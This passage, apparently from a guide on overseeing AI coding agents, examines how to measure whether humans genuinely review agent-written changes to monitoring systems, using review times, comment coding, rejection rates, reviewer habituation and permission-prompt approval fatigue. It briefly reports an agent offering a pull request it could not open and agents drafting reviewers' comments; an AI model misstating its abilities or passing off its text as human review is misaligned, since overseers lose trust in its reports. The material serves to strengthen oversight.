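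Developers took up the AI tools at different times, so He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after adoption with that of coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. This design, called a staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between developers and of events that affected everyone at once. It can't remove the effect of developers choosing whether and when to adopt, because eager developers may have changed how they worked in the same month they started using AI.

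Average output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' preferred estimate of the increase associated with AI use is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The share of changes that the company labeled as AI-written rose from almost zero to about 90%.

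Human review didn't keep up with the company's total volume, which grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, roughly doubling the load on each reviewer. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, based on a flat rate of reverted changes. They caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents. Reverts would be an even weaker signal for changes to a monitor, because a monitor's faults tend to stay hidden.

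### Why longer delays don't mean deeper reading

At this company, He and colleagues also found that AI-written changes after the mandate took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to merge, and 22% longer in total from first commit. They compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size.

That 20% does not prove that reviewers were taking extra care with agents' work, though a manager could present it that way. AI-written changes did draw about 9% more human comments without going through more rounds of correction, which He and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. But they had no measure of active time, and they also describe the delay as a result of authoring speeding up while review capacity doesn't. The changes labelled as AI-written may also have been harder to review for reasons other than size.

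A little queueing theory shows how delay can grow while reading time stays the same. Take one of the example team's reviewers, who has four review hours a week and receives 6⅔ changes that need 30 minutes each. The work fills 83% of those hours. In the simplest model, where changes arrive at random and reading times vary randomly around their average, the mean wait before a review starts is

wait = reading time × ρ / (1 − ρ),

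where ρ is the share of review hours in use. At 83% the wait is five times the reading time, or 2.5 review hours, which is more than half a week for someone who reviews four hours a week. If volume then rises by 14%, ρ reaches 95% and the wait becomes 19 times the reading time, or 9.5 review hours. That is more than two weeks, and the reviewer still spends 30 minutes on each change.

Delays can also shrink because people review less. At the company in the study, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025, and this figure fell in early 2026. But for changes that a person had commented on, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed the slow queue. Elapsed time can help show whether a team is short of reviewers, but it is almost useless for judging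 how well they read.

### What very short times can rule out

Suppose the example team starts recording viewing events and finds a median active time of 4 minutes per change. For a 150-line change, that is 2,250 lines an hour, or 1.6 seconds a line. This speed is three times the fastest in Russell's data and seven and a half times what the team assumed. At least half of the reviews were this fast or faster.

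If the team had claimed that its reviewers read every line, this would refute the claim for those reviews, but only after the team set aside repeat approvals of an unchanged edit, reviews done in another program, and changes that mostly moved or regenerated existing code. In the remaining reviews, people would have approved 150 new lines in less time than they need to read them.

A long active time doesn't prove that a review was substantive. A 40-minute review may consist of 5 minutes of reading and 35 minutes with the tab open, or of 40 minutes spent reading code that the reviewer never understood. A short time doesn't prove that a review was poor, either. An engineer who built the monitor may go straight to the two lines that matter and judge them well in four minutes. Four minutes is too short to read the full change, but only a test with known faults would show whether the engineer can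 catch problems without doing so.

### 1.2 seconds per insurance claim

A very short review time can be strong evidence that approval isn't substantive. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a claims process at the health insurer Cigna. Software checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which Cigna would cover the procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 claims in 10 seconds.

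The review time alone was enough to reveal the problem, without judging any single denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and a doctor can't open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone read it.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July press release, Cigna (2023) complained of media misrepresentations and described PxDx as a way to speed up payments to doctors. In a longer statement, Cigna added that the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, applies only after treatment, pays 94% of claims automatically and uses no AI. Cigna also said that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but it gave no figure of its own for how long they take. The former executive who built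 the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna argued in federal court that it had kept its promise of a decision by a medical director because doctors operated the system. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge held that such a promise isn't met when an algorithm decides and a director "pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and he dismissed some of their claims on other grounds. As of August 2026, the parties were still taking depositions, with a trial set for November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

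Cigna's defense is partly reasonable, because a doctor's reading may add nothing when a simple rule can settle a case. But in that case the decision was made by rule, and the doctor's signature shouldn't imply that the doctor made it. Similarly, a software team that uses a rule to approve low-risk changes should record those as automated approvals and leave them out of its count of human ones.

### Padding, and limits on volume

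Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. If a team did the reverse and required, say, 20 minutes per change to prevent rubber-stamping, reviewers with a long queue would soon learn to open the change and do other work until the time was up. Under Goodhart's law, a count stops measuring what it used to once it becomes a target. He et al. cite this law in connection with Cigna's output target.

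If reviewers pad their active times, the times bunch just above the minimum, or they jump in the week of the announcement while reviewers ask no more questions and look up no more logs than before. He et al. ran similar checks on the output target. They found that output barely rose when the company announced the target, and that developers had not split their work into smaller changes. Padding is less likely if the team uses short times only to choose reviews for a follow-up conversation, and keeps them out of performance ratings.

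A limit on volume deals with the cause more directly. At 30 minutes per change and four hours a week, each of the example team's three reviewers can handle eight changes, or 1,200 lines. Together they can review 24 changes a week, enough for the current 20. If the volume tripled to 60, the team would need eight reviewers. The limit should count lines as well as changes, or agents' work will arrive in fewer, larger pieces. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* also advises keeping preparation and inspection to two hours, which would split each reviewer's four hours into at least two sittings.

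If the limit is 24 changes per reviewer, the team has to decide beforehand what happens to the 25th. If it goes through unread, the changes over the limit are still being rubber-stamped. For changes to oversight systems, it is safer to hold the extra changes and have agents submit fewer until the queue clears.

The evidence for limits is the capacity calculation and correlations like the one in the Chromium OS study, which recommends balancing reviewers' loads. A trial that imposed a limit and counted the faults reviewers found would be better evidence. Hiring five more reviewers may also help less than expected from the added hours. If Porter and colleagues are right that expertise matters most, 30 minutes of review is worth less from someone who has never worked on the monitor than from someone who has.

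## Measuring what reviewers say

A reviewer who spends four minutes on a change may still notice what matters in it, and a written comment can be evidence that they did. Code-hosting platforms keep every comment with its author and time, so a team can study past reviews without installing anything. Deciding which comments count is harder, because GitHub records "Thanks!" and "Why does this stop paging the on-call engineer?" as one comment each.

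### Four measures

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | Changes a person reviewed ÷ all changes | A one-click approval counts |
| Substantive human comment | Changes with at least one substantive comment by a person ÷ all changes | Someone has to judge every comment |
| Comments per thousand lines | Human comments ÷ thousands of lines added or removed | Falls when changes get longer, even if people comment as often |
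| Independent review | Changes reviewed by someone other than the person who directed the agent ÷ all changes | The platform may not record who directed the agent |

A substantive comment is about what the change does or risks. Comments on style, thanks and instructions to an agent don't count. The share of changes with a substantive comment is the most informative of the four measures for an oversight system. Comments per thousand lines works badly for settings, because one question about a one-line threshold change gives a rate of 1,000, while the same question about a 2,000-line change gives 0.5.

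### Sorting comments into types

A coding guide with examples makes the judgments more consistent. These comments are invented:

| Type | Example | Substantive? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault or risk | "This also drops alerts from overnight jobs." | Yes |
| Question about purpose or effect | "Which sessions scored between 70 and 84 last month?" | Yes |
| Report of a check | "I replayed last week's logs and we would have lost three real alerts." | Yes |
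| Style or naming | "Please use the plural here." | No |
| Instruction to an agent | "Rebase this and rerun the tests." | No |
| Acknowledgement | "LGTM" (looks good to me) | No |

Some comments fit two types. "Fix this, it drops the overnight alerts" instructs an agent and also identifies a fault, so it should count as substantive.

Filtering review comments can greatly reduce their number. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that open-source projects had accepted by August 2025. Only 1,501 (22%) had review comments, with 9,403 comments in total. The researchers removed bots' comments, bare acknowledgements, comments in other languages and comments by developers outside their sample, which left 2,735.

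*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the files that give coding agents their standing instructions, counts a comment as substantive only if the coder can identify at least one concern that it raises. This rule is useful for borderline cases. The coders did not know who had written each comment. A team should hide authorship too, since a coder may give a respected colleague's vague remark the benefit of the doubt. The study counts concerns about naming as substantive, so its totals would be higher than those from the guide above.

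### Checking that two coders agree

Two people should code the same comments separately before anyone relies on the totals. Raw agreement is misleading when most comments are of one type. If 80 of 100 comments are not substantive, a coder who marks everything "not substantive" will agree with a perfect coder 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

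Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 comments as substantive. They agree that 15 comments are substantive and 75 are not, so observed agreement is 90%. By chance, both would choose "substantive" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "not substantive" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so expected agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. If one of the coders had instead marked every comment "not substantive", kappa would be zero.

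A kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is usually called "substantial" agreement, and anything higher "almost perfect" (*A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, 2020). Agreement is higher on simple distinctions than on fine ones. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, kappa was 0.918 for whether a comment was substantive and averaged 0.72 for which concern it raised.

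When agreement is low, the coders should discuss the conflicts, revise the guide and code a fresh batch. The two coders in *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) raised kappa from 0.66 to 0.82 this way on one of their questions, and one of them then coded the remaining 1,100 comments alone. The example team has only three reviewers, who would otherwise be grading each other, so at least one coder should come from outside the team.

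### Who counts as the author

The largest of the public-repository studies found less discussion of agent-written changes than of human-written ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sampled 3,000 GitHub repositories that contained both kinds of change and retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them. In the comparison, which mostly covers May 2025 to February 2026, 50.2% of agent-written changes received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of human-written ones.

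They also recorded which people took part in each review. The figures below are averages across projects:

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who directed the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

How much of this is independent review depends on who counts as the author of the agent's changes. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to edit a monitor, reads the result and merges it. The engineer has done an independent review if the agent counts as the author, but has reviewed their own work if the agent counts as a tool.

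On the first view, the last three rows all count as independent review for agent-written changes, so 65.5% of those changes had it, against 48.0% of human-written changes. On the second view, 25.4% of agent-written changes had it. Agarwal and colleagues consider both views defensible and cite the reversal as a reason to distrust conclusions drawn from such data alone.

When an engineer asks an AI agent to change an oversight system, the engineer should count as the author of the change. GitHub has a similar safeguard to keep people from approving work they requested from its coding agent. The engineer's reading of the agent's code still has some value, so a team can report it separately.

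### Instructions in place of criticism

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked at what kind of comments people leave. They used AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests released in 2025, and compared 9,616 agent-written changes with 5,574 human-written ones from the same popular repositories. People took part in reviewing almost the same share of each, 30.1% and 30.8%, but in different ways:

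| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed changes with only AI reviews | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed changes with only human reviews | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed changes with both | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| Human comments that were instructions to agents | 25.92% | 1.63% |

A team that counted every comment from a human account would therefore overstate how much people were evaluating agents' work. The overstatement could be larger than 25.92%, because the remaining comments include "lgtm", "done" and "thanks". Duma et al. tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but gave up when their annotators kept disagreeing. Coders in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* were able to make a similar distinction, probably because they had to name a concern.

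Sorting comments by their wording can also miss substantive review. Duma and colleagues used a program that looks for an agent's name near a verb such as "fix" or "run". It would classify a comment telling Copilot to fix a serious fault as an instruction, even though the person had found the fault.

### How the gap closes with weighting

A third comparison comes from Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, who propose auditing whether AI researchers understand their own projects. They analyzed 2,135 public repositories from 224 organizations that do AI development, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counted as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks. These are the results for June 2026:

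| Type of change | Merged | Reviewed, counting each change equally | Reviewed, weighted by contributors | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 33,535 | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | 9,697 | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 7,781 | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

The last row covers accounts that merged at least 300 changes in at least one quarter during the study. Bodkin and colleagues, who call these accounts fleet operators, identified them by volume alone, so some of their changes may be automated without AI.

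In a typical month from October 2025, the review rate for changes with detected AI use was 8.1 percentage points below the rate for other changes. The gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors. An invented example shows how weighting can raise the rate for AI-written changes. One project has ten contributors and reviews 90 of its 100 AI-written changes. Another has one contributor, who merges 400 AI-written changes and gets a review on 200. Counting each change equally, people reviewed 290 of 500, or 58%. Weighted by contributors, the rate is (10 × 90% + 1 × 50%) / 11, or 86%.

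The weighted rate describes the habits of projects where most contributors work, and it suggests that those projects review AI-written changes about as often as others. The unweighted rate describes how much code was merged without review. The unweighted rate matters more for an oversight system, because an unreviewed change is just as dangerous if it came from one prolific engineer.

Comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 46% of that rate by June 2026 for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Bodkin et al. read this as a possible sign of declining attention. For reviewed changes without detected AI use, comments per change fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.45 to 1.10, while the average change grew from about 370 lines to 600. Most of the decline in their rate therefore came from longer changes. Reviewed changes with detected AI use also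 had about 1.1 comments each in June 2026 but averaged 770 lines, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in rate between the two groups.

This is only partly reassuring. If longer changes contain more places for a fault, the same number of comments covers a smaller share of those places. But the line counts include generated files, which nobody expects a reviewer to discuss.

### Anthropic's 16% and 54%

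In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced an AI reviewer that the company already ran on nearly all of its own changes. It reports that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the reviewer. The reviewer doesn't approve changes, and the announcement describes approval as "still a human call".

The AI reviewer's comments could account for the rise, so it doesn't show that people were reviewing more deeply. Suppose people wrote all the comments on the original 16% of changes. If the AI then commented substantively on 50% of changes and people on 8%, including 4% where both commented, the total would be 54% even though human commenting had halved. Human commenting could also have risen. Anthropic doesn't separate human comments from AI comments in the figure or define "substantive".

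The AI's comments may still be useful. Anthropic reports that its AI reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a service's authentication, and that the engineer said afterwards they wouldn't have caught it. But a comment's value depends partly on whether anyone acts on it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) studied automated reviewers on GitHub and found that 60% of valid human comments led to a code change, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. Anthropic reports that engineers mark less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but doesn't say how many lead to a fix.

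A team that introduces an AI reviewer should report human and AI comments separately, both before and after the introduction. If the human share of comments falls, people may be leaving the work to the AI, or the AI may be raising their points before they do.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

One result in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the evidence of thinner discussion. The study analyzed 278,790 review conversations, each about a particular block of changed code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human-written code.

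Each comment counts as a round, including the agent's replies. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so those about agents' code averaged about 1.97. An agent replied in about two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code, which leaves at most about 1.3 comments per conversation from people. In one 16-turn conversation, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then admitted that it couldn't, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. That exchange took effort, but much of it was about the agent's abilities.

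Questions meant to understand the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code but only 17% on agent-written code. People were also more likely to suggest an edit without asking anything or identifying a weakness when an agent had written the code. Reviewers may see little point in asking an agent why it did something, but for a change to an oversight system, that question is often the most useful comment they can make.

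### Why the results differ

| Study | What it counts | Agent-written compared with human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Changes with no review comments | More: 50.2% against 37.9% |
| Duma and colleagues | Changes with any visible human participation | About the same: 30.1% against 30.8% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Merged changes with a formal human review | Fewer, or no difference once weighted |
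| Zhong and colleagues | Comments per conversation | 11.8% more |

These results can all be true at once because the average length of a conversation excludes changes that nobody discusses. People may comment on fewer of agents' changes but need more exchanges to get a problem fixed when they do comment.

Results also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate for human-written changes. A study that ended in summer 2025 would have missed most of this decline. The trend is for whole projects, so it doesn't contradict evidence that individual reviewers comment less as they get used to agents.

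All four studies identify agents by visible traces such as account names, branch names or notes in the code's history. Their human-written groups therefore contain some AI-written changes, which probably makes the human and AI groups look more alike than they are. The studies also cover public repositories, where a maintainer may never have met the contributor. None measured changes to monitors inside an AI company, so a team should use their definitions but not treat their percentages as targets.

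### Silent reading and borrowed words

A missing comment does not show that a reviewer was careless. Most changes are sound, so a careful reviewer will often have no fault to report. They may also have settled their questions in a chat or a meeting. Duma and colleagues had to classify changes without comments as unreviewed because their data could not distinguish silent approval from no review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, makes the related point that repository records reveal little about the criteria reviewers apply but never write down.

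A reviewer's silence across many changes is more suspicious than silence on one. If a reviewer approves 30 threshold changes without asking anyone which sessions would stop triggering alerts, they either looked up the answers or didn't consider the question.

A detailed comment can also mislead, because an AI system may have written it. Zhong and colleagues warn that human accounts may post AI-written text, and GitHub doesn't record when they do. One of the engineers at Manji's startup had agents draft his reviews. Such a comment may be correct and may prevent a bad merge, but it is weak evidence that the person understood the change. Length and polish don't show understanding, because an AI system can easily produce both. A colleague can check by asking the reviewer to explain the point without notes, which takes a minute and works best on the day of the review.

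### 48 comments at the example team

Suppose the example team classifies all its comments and finds a substantive human comment on 48 of its 240 changes, or 20%. Reviewers sent back 12 of the 240 changes, but the team doesn't know how many of those 12 had a substantive comment. Between 36 and 48 of the 228 approved changes therefore had one, depending on whether all or none of the 12 did. That means reviewers approved between 180 and 192 changes (79% to 84% of approvals) without recording any thought about what the change did.

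Once the team has checked that agents didn't post or draft the comments, it can say that reviewers engaged with the substance of up to 48 of the 240 changes (20%). This doesn't show that reviewers ignored the other 192, and 20% isn't obviously low. In the AI repositories that Bodkin and colleagues studied, 20% to 26% of merged changes from accounts outside the high-volume group had any human comment on the code, including comments about style.

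A breakdown of the 48 changes that received comments is more informative than the total. If each of the three reviewers handled 80 changes and one commented on 40 of them, or half, the other two commented on 8 out of 160, or 5%. Unless those two had much simpler changes, the team should find out why they commented so rarely. It should also check whether any comments concerned permissions or approval rules, where approving without comment is riskiest.

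For the 192 silent changes, the team can add a question to the sampled self-reports it uses for review time, asking reviewers what would have made them refuse the change. A reviewer who read the change can usually name something specific, such as a session type that the new threshold would miss.

### A short note with each approval

The team could also require reviewers of oversight changes to write two or three sentences before approving, saying what they checked, what they looked at outside the edit, and what would have led them to refuse. For the threshold change, a good note might be: "I read the 31 sessions that scored 70 to 84 last month. All were test runs. I'd have refused if any had touched credentials."

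Notes let a careful reviewer leave evidence of the review even when a change is sound. A colleague can also check some of the claims, for example by rerunning the search to see whether it returns 31 sessions. At two minutes each, notes on 240 changes would take 8 hours, a third of the 24 hours the team had left after reading at 300 lines an hour.

However, required notes soon become formulaic. Reviewers can paste "checked logic and tests, no concerns" every time, or ask an agent to write something more convincing. Requiring a fact that appears in neither the edit nor its description makes pasting harder, but an agent with access to the logs can find that fact too. None of these studies tested whether such notes improve review. The team should count required notes separately from voluntary comments. Otherwise, the share of changes counted as having a substantive comment will jump from 20%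 to nearly 100% on the day the rule takes effect.

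## Reading rejection rates and how they drift

A rejection is stronger evidence of review than a comment, because it holds up the change. The example team rejected 12 of 240 changes (5%), a rate that either careful or careless reviewers could have produced.

### What counts as a rejection

GitHub lets a reviewer approve a change, request changes, or comment without giving a verdict. Someone can also close a pull request without merging it, and an author can withdraw one after a critical comment. Often the author fixes the problem the reviewer raised and gets an approval, so the record shows no rejection even though the review worked.

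Suppose the example team counts each change once, by its first formal verdict, and then looks for objections that never became formal:

| What the team counts | Changes | Share of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without merging | 3 | 1.25% |
| Closed, or sent back for correction | 12 | 5% |
| Closed, sent back, or corrected after a comment and then approved | 30 | 12.5% |

The highest rate is ten times the lowest, though both describe the same 12 weeks of work. The last row is the best measure of how often review altered a change, and the first row is the best measure of how often review stopped one for good. A team should state which events it counts and keep to that definition. Otherwise, reviewers who switch from formal requests to informal comments will seem to have become more lenient.

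Many rejections have nothing to do with faults. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected agent-written changes from popular open-source repositories. Only 35.7% had evidence that the agent's work had failed, such as a failing test or a reviewer's report that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged changes, and in 15.4% of them the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer had added corrections directly.

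Both samples came from a set of 9,799 changes, of which 36.9% were rejected. If the samples are representative, about 13% of all the changes were rejected for a visible failure, and another 10% were accepted after a reviewer corrected them. The raw rejection rate therefore overstates how often people turned down faulty work, and it leaves out the faulty work they repaired.

Missing reasons are common elsewhere too. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 38.8% of rejected AI-written security changes were closed without an explanation and 12.3% after a period of inactivity. For oversight changes, the team can require a reason from a short list (fault, duplicate, no longer needed, timed out) and count only faults as rejections.

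### Why the rate can't show what reviewers miss

Let p be the share of changes that are faulty, d the chance that a reviewer catches a fault, and f the share of sound changes that reviewers send back anyway. Faulty changes that reviewers catch make up p·d of the total. Sound changes make up 1 − p of the total, and reviewers send back a fraction f of those. The rejection rate R is the sum:

R = p·d + (1 − p)·f

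A fault here means anything that should have stopped the change, which is a broader category than the serious faults assumed earlier to affect one change in 500. Suppose the example team somehow knows that f is 2%. It still has one equation and two unknowns, because each value of d implies a different share of faulty changes:

p = (R − f) / (d − f)

| Chance of catching a fault | Faulty changes | Caught | Missed | Sound changes sent back |
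|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8 | 7 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 60% | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 | 3 |

Every row adds up to the same 12 rejections. In the first, the team has almost nothing to worry about, and in the last it has approved 81 faulty changes. The rejection rate gives no evidence against the last row, though someone who trusts the agents may find it absurd that 37.5% of their changes are faulty. Having an expert sort the 12 rejections into sound and faulty changes wouldn't help either, because that would count the faults reviewers caught, not the ones they missed.

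Reviewers can't have caught more faulty changes than they rejected, so the rejection rate does limit d to at most R/p. If a later audit finds that 10% of all the changes were faulty, the reviewers caught no more than half of them. To measure d itself, the team has to plant known faults.

The rejection rate, R, is almost useless for telling whether reviewers catch rare, serious faults. If one change in 500 has such a fault, reviewers who go from catching all of them to catching none lower R by only 0.2 percentage points, or about half a rejection in 240 changes. Chance alone produces larger swings. For example, 12 rejections in 240 changes are compatible with an underlying rate between about 3% and 8.5%.

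### Approvals that rise with experience

Habituation means responding less strongly to something after encountering it many times. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among people who review agents' code. From the AIDev dataset, they selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes in the first seven months of 2025. Together, these people did 11,429 reviews. The researchers divided each person's reviews, in order, into tenths.

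| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments with no verdict (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

More than half of these reviews gave no verdict, so an approval rate of 42.4% doesn't mean reviewers turned down the rest. Among reviews with a verdict, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%. Because one change can receive several reviews, these per-review rates are also hard to compare with the example team's 5%.

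The drift is largest between the first and last tenths of reviews. Yu and colleagues also split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving. The median delay before a review, which includes waiting, rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

To see whether reviewers had simply become more lenient toward everyone, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 human-written changes from the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved in 30.7% of their reviews of agents' changes and 37.8% of their reviews of people's. The rate for agents had reached 41.7% by July, while the rate for people had fallen to 29.1% by June. (The July figure for people was lower still, at 22.2%, but it covers only 207 reviews.)

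This counts against general leniency. But Yu and colleagues could not compare reviewers individually, because only 26 had reviewed enough of agents' work in both periods. The human-written changes may also have become harder, if agents were taking over the simple fixes.

### Trust, backlog or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents' work deserved more trust. They may have had growing backlogs and approved changes when in doubt. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely after many changes caused no trouble.

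The researchers favor habituation as the explanation for rising approval rates, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those with stable rates left about as many as before. The median size of agents' changes hardly moved, so easier work doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

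The evidence from comments is weaker than it looks, because a review with no verdict usually consists of comments and an approval often has none. Reviewers who start approving where they used to comment will therefore leave fewer comments, even if they read just as carefully. Justified trust would also lead people to check less, as a manager checks a reliable colleague's work less often than a new hire's. Yu and colleagues accept that some of the reduced effort may be rational.

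They also had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and the agents received updates during 2025. The formula shows how much depends on that. Treat the change-request rates as rejection rates, keep f at 2%, and suppose that reviewers caught 60% of faults at the start:

| | Faulty changes | Chance of catching a fault | Rejection rate | Faulty changes approved, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
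| Start | 15.9% | 60% | 11.2% | 63 |
| Later, if agents improved | 6.2% | 60% | 5.6% | 25 |
| Later, if reviewers slackened | 15.9% | 25% | 5.6% | 119 |

With the same drop in change requests, the number of faulty changes that get through either falls by more than half or nearly doubles.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second paper on the same data, found that approvals rose gradually. Comments became fewer, but the paper found no decline in vocabulary, technical detail or requests for action across 10,104 inline comments. A team that waits for comments to turn bland would probably miss the drift. The paper also gives nearly the same figures by tenths as the first one but attributes them to only the 173 reviewers with at least 20 reviews, so the rise from 27.9% to 42.4% may not describe all 400 reviewers.

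*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on quality from 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Acceptance rose with an agent's track record in the repository, from 31–37% to 70%. The researchers detected no difference between merged and rejected changes in most of what they examined, including tests and reported measurements. When they ran 30 of the merged changes themselves, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse.

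So maintainers seem to have relied on an agent's reputation, which was a poor guide to whether a particular change worked. The 30 changes were not a random sample, though, and maintainers may have noticed qualities that the researchers didn't record. Even so, this evidence is closer to what an overseer needs to know than another approval rate, because someone checked the work after it was approved.

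### Permission prompts

People refuse even less often when an agent asks to run a single command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

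Answering a prompt is a different task from reviewing code. The person who gave the agent its task must decide, in the middle of other work, whether one command may run now, and may have to do this hundreds of times a day. A code reviewer sees a finished change with a description and test results, and is usually not the person who requested it. Most commands are also harmless, so a low refusal rate could be correct. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they object when a question seems worth their time (though rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to steer an agent).

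For permission prompts, d has been measured as well as R. A research vendor hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, once per session, replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people at different points, not from following anyone over time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was introducing an automated check to replace the prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

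### A court that seldom refuses

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search the targets of foreign intelligence investigations, and it normally hears only the government's side. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. According to Justice Department figures reported by the technology magazine CIO, it approved all 1,856 requests it received in 2012.

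The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied to the critics in two letters to Congress. Walton (2013) explained that the approval rate of over 99% covered only final applications. The government must normally submit a proposed version at least seven days before the final one. A staff lawyer at the court looks for weaknesses, often phones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. If the judge has doubts, the government can add facts, narrow its request or drop it. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. Walton warned that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change is substantial and whether the court alone caused it.

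Official figures now exist for both ways of counting. In its report for 2025, the Department of Justice (2026) counts 254 final applications, 250 of which sought electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified eight. The report also includes the court administrators' count of 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. The court changed or refused 3% of applications by the first count and 39% by the second.

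A software team can borrow definitions from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which reports on applications for surveillance orders. Its report for 2024 counts a proposed order as modified only if the court changed its substance, for example by shortening the surveillance. It also counts an application as denied if the government withdrew it after learning that the court wouldn't grant it. A software team would likewise count a code change withdrawn after an objection as rejected, and wouldn't count fixing a typo as a correction.

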